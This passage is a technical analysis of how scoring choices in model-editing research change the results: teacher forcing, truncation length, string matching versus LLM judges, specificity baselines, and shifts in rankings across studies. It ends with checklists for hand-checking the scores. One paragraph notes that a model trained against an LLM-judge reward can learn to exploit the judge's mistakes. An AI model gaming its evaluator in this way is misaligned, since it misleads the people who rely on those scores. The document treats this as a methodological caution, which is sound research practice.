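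After Gu and colleagues edited Llama 3 with RLEdit, a hypernetwork method, 72.5% of its answers to the edited questions were exact matches without teacher forcing, but the judge accepted only 58.9%. The judge must therefore have rejected exact matches on at least 13.6% of the questions. The most likely reason is that the two methods scored different amounts of text. Exact match may have covered only as many tokens as the gold answer has, while the judge also read whatever followed. Gu and colleagues took their judge template from Yang and colleagues, so the judge may have rejected a right answer just because the model repeated itself afterward.

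The judge scored some models higher than exact match did. It gave AlphaEdit 84.4%, compared with 78.0% under exact match, and the unedited model 34.0%, compared with 18.1%. A longer output gives the judge more chances to find both a correct answer in different words and a contradiction, so the net effect on the score depends on what the model tends to write.

Much of this objection applies to the evaluation settings rather than to the judges themselves. Ikram and colleagues stop the model at the first full stop or line break, or after 40 tokens. Baser and colleagues allow 32 tokens and tell the judge to accept a fact that the text has already established, without imagining how a cut-off sentence would have ended. Later text is sometimes relevant, though. If the model says "Labour" and then retracts it, a judge that doesn't see the retraction is grading a different answer from the one the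 user received.

A possible compromise is a prompt in *H-Mem* that has a language model reduce an answer to its "minimal core fact". This would remove repetition and harmless remarks before scoring, but the prompt has no rule for which half of a retracted answer the model should keep.

The grading rule affects scores more when researchers also train the model for what the rule rewards. Li and colleagues follow each edit with reinforcement learning that rewards a matching final answer, the right format, consistent reasoning, and concise text without stray tokens. On zsRE, this raised the judge's score for a Llama 3 model edited with FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9%, but the same training raised the unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. The edited model had apparently stored many of the new facts without stating them in a form that the judge would accept. Some of the gain may come from the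 model learning to stop after the answer, which would raise the score only under a rubric that fails repetition. If an LLM judge supplies the reward, the model can also learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, so the final evaluation should use a different judge or human raters.

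## How the amount of text scored changes the result

When edited models do much worse under an LLM judge than under string matching, the cause may be a change in the text being scored rather than the judge. Researchers who change the scorer often also use a different prompt, generate the answer differently or let it run longer, so they may attribute the gap to the wrong change.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports results for its editor, GLIME, under "teacher forcing" and "autoregressive decoding". The two settings differ in scoring as well as decoding, although their names mention only decoding. The teacher-forcing scores are match ratios, while the autoregressive scores come from checking whether the answer appears in up to 16 tokens that the model generates from a question-and-answer prompt in its chat format.

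On MQuAKE facts, a Qwen2.5 model edited with AlphaEdit scored 98.6% on the edited statements with teacher forcing and 20.1% without it. On paraphrases, its score was slightly higher without teacher forcing, rising from 36.9% to 38.9%, and GLIME's rose from 71.6% to 81.2%. Removing teacher forcing can hardly explain an increase, so the prompt or the containment rule must have raised these scores. The prompt probably also explains much of AlphaEdit's fall on the edited statements. Those are unfinished sentences, such as "jazz was created in the country of", while the paraphrases are questions, which fit a question-and-answer prompt better.

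Gu and colleagues report 96.16 for AlphaEdit with teacher forcing and 78.00 without it, but the first figure is probably a match ratio and the second an all-token score. If both cover the same tokens after the same prompt, the whole gap comes from the partial credit that a match ratio gives.

### The four settings in the Mirage study

Yang and colleagues tested these changes separately. They divided evaluation into four settings and compared the usual choices in editing research with those in their WILD framework ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"), which follows standard practice in question answering.

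| Setting | Usual editing evaluation | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | A short instruction, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Autoregressive decoding |
| Truncation | At the length of the gold answer | At a stop token, such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
| Metric | Match ratio | Usually an LLM judge |

Their example is the question of who wrote "If I Were a Boy", with the gold answer "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under the usual settings, the model's five predictions are "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which earns 3/5. Under WILD, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and the judge gives it 0. The score falls because the text changed, not because a judge replaced the match ratio. A match ratio would also give "Beyoncé is the writer" 0, since none of its words matches the gold answer at the same position.

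The study's headline result is a fall from 96.8% to 38.5%. The lower figure is the average for six editing methods on QAEdit, with each edit made separately to a Llama 2 chat model. The published abstract describes the higher figure as previously reported, but it also equals the same six methods' average on the same questions under the usual settings, so harder questions can't explain the gap. Average scores across all three models that Yang and colleagues tested also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

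### Changing one setting at a time

Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and 3,000 random QAEdit items for their controlled experiments. The table combines their results for the edited questions. "Natural" means the model stops at a stop token. The averages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Instruction | Generation | Length | Scorer | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
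|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Teacher forcing | Gold | Match ratio | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| No | Autoregressive | Gold | Match ratio | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 | 93.1 |
| No | Autoregressive | Gold | Judge | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
| No | Autoregressive | Natural | Judge | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 | 29.8 |
| Yes | Teacher forcing | Gold | Match ratio | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
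| Yes | Autoregressive | Gold | Match ratio | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Yes | Autoregressive | Gold | Judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Yes | Autoregressive | Natural | Judge | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 1.8 points and left FT-M's unchanged. With the instruction, ROME's score fell by 7.9 points and FT-M's by 13.7. Teacher forcing inflates scores more when the model makes more mistakes. The clearest case is GRACE with the instruction, which fell from 41.2% to 3.6%. Nearly all of its original score came from tokens that the model got right only because the evaluator had supplied the earlier ones.

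Replacing the match ratio with the judge made little difference when the text stayed the same. ROME fell from 96.7% to 95.4% without the instruction and from 85.1% to 78.3% with it. The scores fell because the judge gives no credit for partly right answers. In the study's latest version, from May 2025, ROME's score with the instruction is 78.9% in the comparison of scorers but still 78.3% in the comparison of lengths. This discrepancy barely affects the result. The latest version also drops an earlier statement that human validation supported the judge, and states only that LLM judges align with human judgement.

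Scores fell much further when the model was allowed to stop naturally. Without the instruction, ROME fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M from 100% to 20.2%, with the same judge and edited weights. With the instruction, both methods lost a little over 22 points.

The prompt began with the instruction "Please answer the question", followed by the question and a label for the answer. The instruction made the edited fact harder to elicit, which lowered every score at gold length. But it also seems to have helped the models stop generating, since FT-M's score with natural stopping rose from 20.2% to 52.8%.

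Because of these opposite effects, the loss from each change depends on whether the prompt already includes the instruction. The next table gives the loss in points, averaged over the five methods.

| Change | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing to autoregressive decoding | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| Match ratio to judge | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Gold length to natural stopping | 60.9 | 20.0 |

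The score falls by 62.7 points in total, from 97.1 under the usual settings to 34.4 under WILD. The change of metric alone therefore accounts for between 4% and 11% of the fall. If the same shares apply to the Llama 2 model, the metric accounts for roughly two to six points of the 58-point headline fall.

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but they count its effect on answer length as part of that problem. When length is separated from the rest of teacher forcing, length matters far more without the instruction, and the two matter about equally with it.

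These step sizes are approximate. With the same Llama 3 model, ROME scored 69.1% on QAEdit under WILD in the study's main experiment but 55.6% in the controlled experiment. A random sample of 3,000 questions would rarely be off by more than two points, so something else must differ between the two experiments.

### What the extra text contains

Yang and colleagues found repetition, irrelevant information and incorrect information in what the edited models wrote beyond the length of the gold answer. They give an example of each but no counts. The repetition example is the answer that names Röntgen over and over, and the irrelevant one is the sentence about Mary Kom's boxing.

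In the third example, the question is "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" and the gold answer is "April 1st". The model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". If the evaluator cuts this off at the length of the gold answer, only "April 1st" remains, which matches the gold answer even though the full sentence gives the answer as April 2nd. Similarly, Mary Kom's name begins a sentence about something else. Truncating at gold length can therefore cause a wrong or irrelevant sentence to be scored as correct because of its opening words.

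Edited models probably keep generating text after the answer partly because of how researchers train the edits. Jung and colleagues, for example, define the basic editing objective as making the new answer more probable after the prompt. This objective doesn't train the model to stop after the new answer unless that answer includes an end marker. Yang and colleagues list reliable stopping among their goals for future editing methods.

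The choice of scorer also matters more when the scored text extends past the gold answer. Without the instruction, FT-M had an autoregressive match ratio of 100%, so essentially every output began with the whole gold answer. A containment search of the full outputs would therefore have given FT-M about 100%, while the judge gave it 20.2%. At gold length, replacing the match ratio with the judge didn't change FT-M's score at all. The small effect of the metric in the controlled experiments thus applies only to very short text. Yang and colleagues couldn't repeat that comparison on the full outputs, because a match ratio can only be computed on an output as long as the gold answer.

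The judge's rule against repetition explains part of this 80-point difference, but how much is unknown without counts of each kind of extra text. A judge that accepted repetition would still reject the April answer.

Jung and colleagues' results for GLIME fall between these extremes. They scored outputs of at most 16 tokens by containment, then had GPT-4o judge the same outputs. On a Llama 3.1 model edited with MQuAKE facts, the score for edited statements fell from 83.0% to 77.5%, and for paraphrases from 80.0% to 74.6%. They instructed GPT-4o only to check whether the answer matched the gold answer in meaning, with no rule against repetition. Both the short limit and the more lenient rubric would keep the gap between the two scoring methods small.

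### Why GRACE and WISE fall furthest

In the main QAEdit experiment with Llama 3, GRACE's score fell from 99.9% under the usual settings to 1.8% under WILD, and WISE's fell from 91.0% to 12.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute these drops mainly to incorrect text that follows a correct answer.

That explanation fits WISE. With the instruction, the judge accepted 48.2% of WISE's answers at gold length but only 10.8% when the model stopped naturally. More than half of its answers were already wrong at gold length, before any extra text appeared.

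The explanation fits GRACE only without the instruction, where its score fell from 99.2% to 30.1% when the model wrote more. WILD includes the instruction, and with it GRACE had only 0.3% of answers right even at gold length, so there were almost no right answers for later text to spoil. GRACE applies an edit when the model's internal state is close enough to one stored in its codebook. Adding an instruction changes that state, so the lookup probably finds no match and the model answers as if unedited. It would then score close to zero, because QAEdit tests use only questions that the unedited model got wrong.

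Results from Jung and colleagues support this reading. After they applied all the zsRE edits with GRACE, the Llama model's teacher-forced specificity was 38.8%, the same as before editing. Its teacher-forced score on the edited questions was 37.8%, not far above its pre-edit score of 33.1% against the same new answers. Without teacher forcing, and with the question-and-answer prompt, GRACE scored 2.1%.

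### Separating recall from stopping

A right answer followed by rambling is arguably a failure to stop rather than a failure to recall the edited fact. A developer can often fix this by cutting the output at the first line break or asking for a short answer. Baser and colleagues' rubric, which accepts repeated answers, fits this view.

Yang and colleagues' results for FT-M support the objection. The same edited weights produced acceptable answers to 20.2% of questions without the instruction and 52.8% with it. So on at least 32.6% of the questions, the model could give an acceptable answer but didn't without the instruction.

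Longer text doesn't always lower a score. Park and Jo edited two masked diffusion models, which fill in a block of blank tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When they varied both the output length and the number of steps between 8 and 32, efficacy stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 for one model and between 0.93 and 0.95 for the other. Most edits in this test had one-token targets, so the result may not hold for longer answers.

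However, people who use an edited model have to read its whole output. Li and colleagues score the complete output to detect irrelevant content and loss of fluency. The edit itself may also have caused these problems. After single FT-M edits to Llama 3, specificity on QAEdit was 91.7% under the usual settings but 61.0% under WILD. GRACE scored 100% on specificity, which suggests that this measure compares the edited model with the unedited one. If so, the FT-M edits affected the answers to many unrelated questions, and the usual settings hid most of that damage.

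Giving each output two scores would separate the problems. A first-answer score records whether the first complete answer to the question is right, and a whole-output score records whether the entire output is an acceptable answer. The examples below are invented and use the gold answer "Labour".

| First answer | Whole output | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Acceptable | "Labour" | The model recalled the fact and stopped |
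| Right | Unacceptable | "Labour Labour Labour Labour" | The model recalled the fact but didn't stop |
| Right | Unacceptable | "Labour. No, the Conservatives" | The model gave the new fact, then retracted it |
| Wrong | Acceptable | "The Conservatives. Sorry, it's Labour" | The model corrected itself |
| Wrong | Unacceptable | "The Conservatives" | The model failed to recall the fact |

The second and third rows have the same pair of scores, so the evaluator should also record why an output failed. A stopping rule would fix the repetition but only hide the retraction, which is a sign that the old fact still competes with the new one. On the scale that Ye and colleagues use, a retraction gets 0, while a model that gives the edited fact and then digresses without finishing the question gets 3. But a reader can't tell from a score of 3 alone whether the model forgot the rest of the answer or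 digressed before reaching it.

A person or an LLM judge has to read the whole first statement to score the first answer, because the first few tokens aren't enough, as the April example shows. Pohl and colleagues' human raters scored the first answer this way, but they didn't give a second score for the complete text.

The two averages are related by

whole-output score = first-answer score − spoiled + corrected

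where "spoiled" is the share of outputs with a right first answer but an unacceptable whole, and "corrected" is the share with the reverse. Published averages give only the difference between these two shares, so an evaluator needs to keep both scores for every output.

Yang and colleagues' judge scores at gold length can roughly substitute for first-answer scores. With the instruction, ROME failed on 44.4% of questions under natural stopping. Of that, 21.7 points were already present at gold length and 22.7 came from longer text, so recall and later text contributed about equally. For FT-M, 24.9 points were present at gold length and 22.3 came from longer text. For GRACE, nearly all the failures were already present at gold length. These figures probably understate recall failures, because truncation makes outputs like the April answer look right. They could also overstate recall failures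 where an output began with extra words and truncation cut off the right answer.

Even a true first-answer score can overstate how well an edit worked. Jung and colleagues used WISE to make 1,000 edits to a model, including one that changed Frank R. Strayer's citizenship to Canadian. When they asked about his citizenship, the model wrote "Canada" five times, which looks as if it recalled the fact but failed to stop. It also wrote "Canada" five times when they asked who founded the Tudor dynasty. Evaluators therefore also need first-answer scores on unrelated questions, to distinguish a recalled fact from a word the model now gives regardless of the question.

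Repeated editing makes many methods fail however much text is scored. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to Llama 3 one after another. ROME scored 3.4% on the edited questions under the usual settings and 0.1% under WILD, while MEMIT scored zero under both. Across the three models, all methods except FT-M averaged about 2.8% under WILD, calculated from their results (the 9.3% they give for these methods appears to include FT-M). FT-M scored 92.5% on Llama 3 under the usual settings but 22.9% under WILD, so scoring its first answer and its whole output separately would still be informative.

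## How the scorer changes the comparison of editing methods

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare editing methods, so the size of a scoring error matters less than whether it is the same for every method. If every method had lost the same 58 points in Yang and colleagues' experiments, editing would have seemed less effective overall, but the ranking of methods would not have changed.

### How an error affects a ranking

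Suppose method A truly answers 70% of the questions correctly and method B answers 60%. The table shows how different scoring errors would change A's ten-point lead.

| Scoring error | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Both methods lose 5 points | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| 40% of the questions pass whatever the model writes | 82 | 76 | 6 |
| The scorer misses 20% of A's right answers and none of B's | 56 | 60 | −4 |

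In the second row, the error is the same for both methods. This could happen if 5% of the gold answers were garbled and both methods answered those questions correctly. Both scores are too low, but the comparison is still sound.

In the third row, 400 of the 1,000 questions always pass, which sets a minimum score for every method. The methods keep their order, but the lead shrinks to six points because only the other 600 questions can distinguish them. In the PropMEND tests, joined containment created a similar minimum on the forgetfulness questions that already contained a gold answer.

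The last row reverses the order because the scoring error differs between methods. The error can differ if one method's answers are longer, more repetitive or further from the gold wording than another's. In Kujanpää and colleagues' experiments, for example, the substring search missed a larger share of correct answers when the model answered from memory than when it had the documents in its prompt.

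A formula covers all these cases. If *e* is a method's score minus its true accuracy *T*, then

*S*ᴀ − *S*ʙ = (*T*ᴀ − *T*ʙ) + (*e*ᴀ − *e*ʙ)

A scorer reverses the order of two editing methods only if its errors favor the worse method by more than the true gap between them. Scoring every method 20 points too low leaves the ranking correct. A three-point error on just one method can reverse the order if the two methods' true scores are less than three points apart.

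Nobody knows *T* in a real experiment, but two scorers can reveal that an error depends on the method. Suppose a scorer passes a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of right ones. Its score is then

*S* = α + (1 − α − β)*T*

If a scorer's error rates α and β are the same for every method, its score *S* is a linear function of *T*. When this holds for both scorers, plotting one scorer's scores against the other's gives a straight line. A method far from that line has different error rates from the other methods under at least one scorer, or it produces more of the kinds of answers that the two scorers treat differently by design.

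### A lead that nearly disappears

The clearest example comes from Gu and colleagues, who used three editors to put 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B and scored the results both by exact match without teacher forcing and with an LLM judge. Each cell in the table below gives the exact-match score first and the judge score second.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
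| Unedited | 18.1 / 34.0 | 16.3 / 33.9 | 16.2 / 44.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 / 84.4 | 67.8 / 77.8 | 12.4 / 42.1 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 / 58.9 | 64.8 / 58.4 | 14.2 / 41.0 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 / 56.6 | 49.2 / 52.0 | 16.7 / 44.6 |

Both scorers rank the editors in the same order for efficacy, but the gaps between editors are very different. By exact match, RLEdit is close behind AlphaEdit and 14.0 points ahead of UltraEdit. By the judge's scores, it is 25.5 points behind AlphaEdit and only 2.3 ahead of UltraEdit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. So exact match gives a strong reason to prefer RLEdit to UltraEdit, but the judge's scores give almost none. RLEdit's lead over UltraEdit also shrinks on paraphrases, from 15.6 points by exact match to 6.4 by the judge's scores.

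These scores are far from a straight line. A line through the unedited model and AlphaEdit predicts a judge score of 79.8 at RLEdit's exact-match score, but RLEdit got 58.9. UltraEdit is about 11 points below the line. At least one scorer's error rates must therefore differ between models.

This is probably because RLEdit's model generates more text after a correct answer, which the judge can penalise under its rule against repetition. If so, RLEdit's large lead is in recalling the new fact, and most of that lead disappears when the whole answer has to be usable.

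The experiment on Qwen2.5 7B shows that such an error isn't a fixed property of the editor. AlphaEdit scored 64.0 by exact match and 53.7 with the judge, so this time AlphaEdit was the editor that lost ten points. RLEdit hardly moved, from 42.9 to 41.2, and UltraEdit rose from 23.3 to 31.3. The ranking again stayed the same. But using each editor's disagreement on Llama to correct its exact-match score on Qwen would have raised AlphaEdit's score, whereas the judge lowered it.

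### Rankings that do change

Pohl and colleagues compared rankings of editing methods under three automatic scores, none of which uses an LLM judge. The score they call "argmax" is a token match ratio. Another is based on whether the target answer appears in 20 generated tokens. The third, used only for CounterFact, is the likelihood comparison. The table gives their results for GPT-J with 16 edits at a time.

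| Benchmark | Score | Four closest edits in prompt | All edits in prompt | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Argmax | 0.735 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.278 |
| zsRE | Containment | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.066 |
| CounterFact | Argmax | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| CounterFact | Likelihood | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| CounterFact | Containment | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.200 |
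| MQuAKE | Argmax | 0.330 | 0.345 | 0.211 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| MQuAKE | Containment | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| RippleEdits | Argmax | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.353 |
| RippleEdits | Containment | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.475 | 0.537 | 0.543 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT ranks clearly first by the likelihood comparison, which is the benchmark's original score and the one MEMIT's developers used. It ranks last of four methods by argmax and third by containment. The paper's text says MEMIT does worst under both argmax and containment, but in the published results, LoRA scores lower than MEMIT on containment for both GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

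One possible reason is that the likelihood comparison requires only that the new object become more likely than the old one, while the other two scores require the model to rank the new object first or write it. Another is that each figure seems to combine questions whose answer should change with questions whose answer should stay the same. The unedited model passes 61.4% of the likelihood comparisons. That would be very surprising if they covered only the edited facts, because the benchmark's new objects are improbable by design. MEMIT's lead could therefore come from better edits, less damage to neighbouring facts, or both.

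The strangest result is on RippleEdits, where unedited GPT-J scores higher than every edited version by containment but far lower than all of them by argmax. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern, with the unedited model first by containment (0.562) and last by argmax (0.374). By containment, LoRA is the best of the four editors on GPT-J but scores slightly below the unedited model, so a table without the unedited row would rank LoRA first.

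Part of the explanation is that the benchmark includes forgetfulness questions, on which an unedited model scores 100% by design. That design uses containment scoring, which accepts any existing object on the list of gold answers. A token match ratio compares the model's predictions with one particular string, so it may give little credit to a model that would name a different sibling or award from that list.

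Whether prompt-based editors appear to help depends on the number of edits as well as the scorer. When Pohl and colleagues applied one edit at a time, placing the edit in the prompt gave a containment score of 0.729 on RippleEdits, compared with 0.543 for the unedited model. With 16 edits, both prompt-based editors scored below the unedited model.

Argmax and containment rank editors in the same order in 38 of the 48 pairwise comparisons across both models and all four benchmarks. In seven of the ten reversals, the editors are less than three points apart on one of the two scores. The other three reversals are all on RippleEdits. The largest is for GPT2-XL, where placing all the edits in the prompt scores 10.7 points higher than MEMIT on argmax but 6.6 points lower on containment.

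### Specificity and fixed gold answers

Many benchmarks measure specificity by comparing the edited model's answer with a fixed gold answer, which may differ from the model's answer before the edit. Changing the scorer doesn't solve this problem.

| Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit | Did the edit preserve it? | Score against the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | Gold answer | Yes | 1 |
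| Gold answer | Wrong answer | No | 0 |
| Wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong answer | Different wrong answer | No | 0 |
| Wrong answer | Gold answer | No | 1 |

Even a perfect scorer would produce the last column, so an exact-match score and a judge's score can agree and both misrepresent preservation. The change in the average score is

score after − score before = gained − lost

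where "gained" is the share of questions in the last row and "lost" is the share in the second. Subtracting the unedited model's score, as Park and Jo recommend, shows the net change. It can't reveal gains and losses that cancel, or one wrong answer replacing another.

These cases are common. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama 3 model's response agreed with the gold answer on about 33% of the zsRE specificity questions they sampled and 51% of those from CounterFact. On the other two thirds of the zsRE questions, a judge would already mark the original answer wrong, so an edit could change it completely without lowering the score.

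Gu and colleagues' unedited model has a specificity score of 16.2 by exact match and 44.4 with the judge. An edit that destroyed all of the model's knowledge could lower each score by at most that amount. The judge can therefore detect damage on more questions than exact match can, but still on fewer than half of the total.

The choice of scorer also changes which editor did the most damage. AlphaEdit did the most by exact match, lowering the score by 3.8 points (23% of the original score), while RLEdit did the most by the judge, lowering it by 3.4 points (8%). The two editors' scores differ by less than two points under either scorer, so the reversal could be chance.

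Some specificity scores rise after editing, which can't reflect better preservation because the unedited model is the baseline for what should be preserved. In Gu and colleagues' tests, RLEdit raised teacher-forced specificity from 38.2 to 49.2, while the judge's score fell. Park and Jo made 2,000 edits at once to Dream, a masked diffusion model, and its specificity rose from 0.174 to 0.279.

A change in the form of the answers could explain such increases. An unedited chat model often begins its answer with a full sentence, which a string score counts as wrong. Editing trains it to give short answers, and this may carry over to unrelated questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues' results for AdaEdit, a variant of MEMIT, fit this explanation. After 2,000 zsRE edits, the model produced exactly the gold tokens on 10.0% of specificity questions, up from 0.2%, and the teacher-forced ratio rose from 38.6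 to 48.0, the highest of the ten editors they compared. But the model's most probable next token stayed the same on only 13.8% of the questions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how sensitive the usual scores are by varying a setting in MEMIT that controls how strongly the update must preserve other stored associations. They weakened it in steps by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the whole-answer score stayed between 22.2 and 23.8, slightly above the unedited model's 21.3, and the likelihood score fell only from 89.7 to 87.1. But the share of prompts with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On zsRE, that share fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the teacher-forced ratio was higher at the weakest setting (42.9) than at the strongest (39.4).

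This insensitivity also narrows the differences between editors' scores. Eight of the ten editors modify weights in much the same way as MEMIT. Their whole-answer scores on CounterFact all lie between 21.8 and 24.1, while the share of unchanged top tokens ranges from 61.2% to 76.9%. AlphaEdit has the highest whole-answer score of all ten but ranks seventh on unchanged tokens.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to compare the editors' rankings on CounterFact and zsRE. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.98 for efficacy and 0.97 for unchanged top tokens, but only 0.28 for the whole-answer specificity score. Several editors are practically tied on that score, so small random differences could account for much of the change in ranking.

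Their alternative, the share of unchanged tokens, overstates the loss of knowledge because an edit can change the wording of an answer without changing its content. If a model begins with "The actor was Hugo Weaving" before the edit and "Hugo Weaving" after it, its top token has changed but its answer is the same. The overstatement is probably large on zsRE, where the form of the answers seems to change most. An LLM judge could avoid this problem by comparing the answers before and after the edit with each other instead of with the gold answer.

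### Different questions for different methods

The scorer can also affect which questions are counted. The original RippleEdits procedure skips edits that failed, so a more successful editing method is tested on more questions, and the additional ones may be harder.

Park and Jo tested a correction that helps masked diffusion models learn answers of several tokens. They made 100 single edits to popular subjects and checked them with a substring search. The correction raised the share of successful edits from 18% to 58% for their LLaDA model and from 20% to 70% for Dream. But accuracy on logical generalisation seemed to fall, from 0.33 to 0.14 for LLaDA and from 0.50 to 0.22 for Dream.

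The apparent harm disappeared when the comparison was limited to facts that both versions had edited successfully. On those facts, LLaDA scored 0.33 and Dream scored 0.50, both with and without the correction. The shared sets contain only nine and eight facts, so they can't rule out a small real loss. But they show that the original comparison was unfair, because each version had answered a different set of questions.

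Changing the scorer that decides whether an edit worked would change these sets again. If a judge rejected an edit because the model repeated its answer, all the questions that follow from that edit would be dropped, including any the model could answer. Two papers could then report averages over different questions even if they used the same benchmark and the same scorer for the remaining questions.

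### What agreement between scorers can't show

When exact match and a judge both mark an answer correct, the model has probably given the new fact in response to that question. But both score the same output, so neither score shows how the model would respond if the question were asked in a different form.

Gu and colleagues tested edited models with multiple-choice questions. Option A was the model's original answer and option B was the new answer. One version added "uncertain" as option C. Without any supporting text in the prompt, the unedited Llama model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. After editing, it chose the new answer 79.4% of the time with AlphaEdit, 41.9% with RLEdit and 37.3% with UltraEdit.

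RLEdit's model wrote the new answer exactly on 72.5% of the questions but chose it on 41.9%. The paper's text says that RLEdit and UltraEdit did worse than the unedited model. These figures contradict that, but the statement may refer to the version with the "uncertain" option.

The multiple-choice test is sensitive to wording. Gu and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt with both orders of the two answers. The unedited model averaged 40.7% with the new answer first and 38.4% with the original first, several points above the 33.7% in the main results. AlphaEdit's gain of 45.7 points is much larger than this variation, but RLEdit's gain of 8.2 points is not, and UltraEdit's gain of 3.6 points is too small to interpret.

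These multiple-choice results resemble the judge's efficacy scores more than the exact-match ones, since AlphaEdit is far ahead and the other two editors are close together. This is weak evidence for the judge's scoring of RLEdit, because the judge and the multiple-choice test measure different things and the comparison covers only three editors.

After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests nine editors with negated prompts and true-or-false questions. A model that has learned the new fact shouldn't complete a negated prompt with the new answer. The table gives the range across the nine editors on Llama 3, with success defined as an exact token match.

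| Dataset | New answer after the normal prompt (%) | New answer after the negated prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 |
| WikiData-CounterFact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 |

The paper describes a complete collapse on all four datasets, but this mistake was rare with the editing methods on WikiData-CounterFact. The results also have no row for an unedited model, which might complete a negated prompt with the old answer almost as often. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from editing and how much from the model's general difficulty with negation.

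Liu, Xu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. Llama 3 edited with MEMIT wrote the new answer on 98.2% of the CounterFact prompts but scored 64.6% on the statements. On MQuAKE, the figures were 96.7% and 32.8%.

The method of calculation lowers these percentages. It excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but keeps those it called true before and false afterward. Suppose a model calls 30 of 100 statements true before editing, and afterward calls 25 of those and 45 of the other 70 true. It now calls 70% of all the statements true, but its score is 45 out of 75, or 60%. An unedited model would score zero, so 50% isn't chance level.

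The rule is the same for every editor, but on CounterFact the nine editors' true-or-false scores for Llama 3 range from 46.1% to 76.5%, while their exact-match scores differ by only 2.8 points. AlphaEdit has the lowest exact-match score of the nine and the highest true-or-false score. Its lead on the true-or-false test doesn't carry over to Qwen2.5, where it ranks fifth on that test and sixth on exact match.

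## Checking disagreements by hand

When a string score and a judge's score lead to different conclusions about an editing method, the averages can't show which one to trust, so someone has to read the answers. Two or three people can do this with a few hundred readings if they choose the answers carefully.

### A procedure for a small team

1. For every answer, save the edit, the question, the gold answers, the full output, the question type and the editing method. Also save the exact text that each scorer received.
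2. Score every answer with both the string rule and the judge. If the judge gives marks out of 10, choose a cut-off before reading anything.
3. Run the automatic tests described below and fix any faults they reveal.
4. For each question type and method, count the answers that only the string rule accepted and those that only the judge accepted.
5. Start with the group in which the scorers disagree most often. Read about 20 randomly chosen disagreements, looking at the question, gold answers, full output and matched span, and write down the cause of each.
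6. Turn these notes into a short list of causes, and count how often each occurs in a new random sample.
7. Read a random sample of the answers on which the scorers agree, and estimate the true accuracy.

The exact text matters because the scorer may receive different text from what the team expects. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a benchmark test that was supposed to change the style of the answer labels. One program applied the change, but the program that built the scored prompts did not. Anyone who checked only the first program's prompts would have missed the error.

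In step 4, the team should count disagreements rather than subtract one average from the other, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. Pooling question types can hide a disagreement in the same way, as it did with the forgetfulness questions in the PropMEND tests.

### Tests that need no rater

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the question alone for gold answers | No matches | The questions contain gold answers, which earn credit if the scorer searches them |
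| Score an empty answer | 0% | The scorer searches the question, or one alias is an empty string |
| Score the unedited model on invented edits | Close to 0% | The judge relies on real-world facts, or the old answers contain the new gold strings |
| Shuffle the answers between questions | Close to 0% | Accidental matches, or a judge that is too lenient |
| Record where each match occurs | Mostly whole words near the start of the answer | Matches in the question, inside longer words or late in the text |
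| Submit the gold answer, then the old answer | 100%, then 0% | Faulty normalisation, or a judge that rejects false edits |
| Reword correct answers | No change | Missing aliases |

The first test needs only the benchmark, so the team can run it before editing any model. The second test checks the whole scoring program and can expose faults unrelated to the questions. For example, the usual normalisation removes articles, which turns the name of the English band The The into an empty string. Every text contains the empty string, so a containment search would accept any response to a question whose correct answer is The The.

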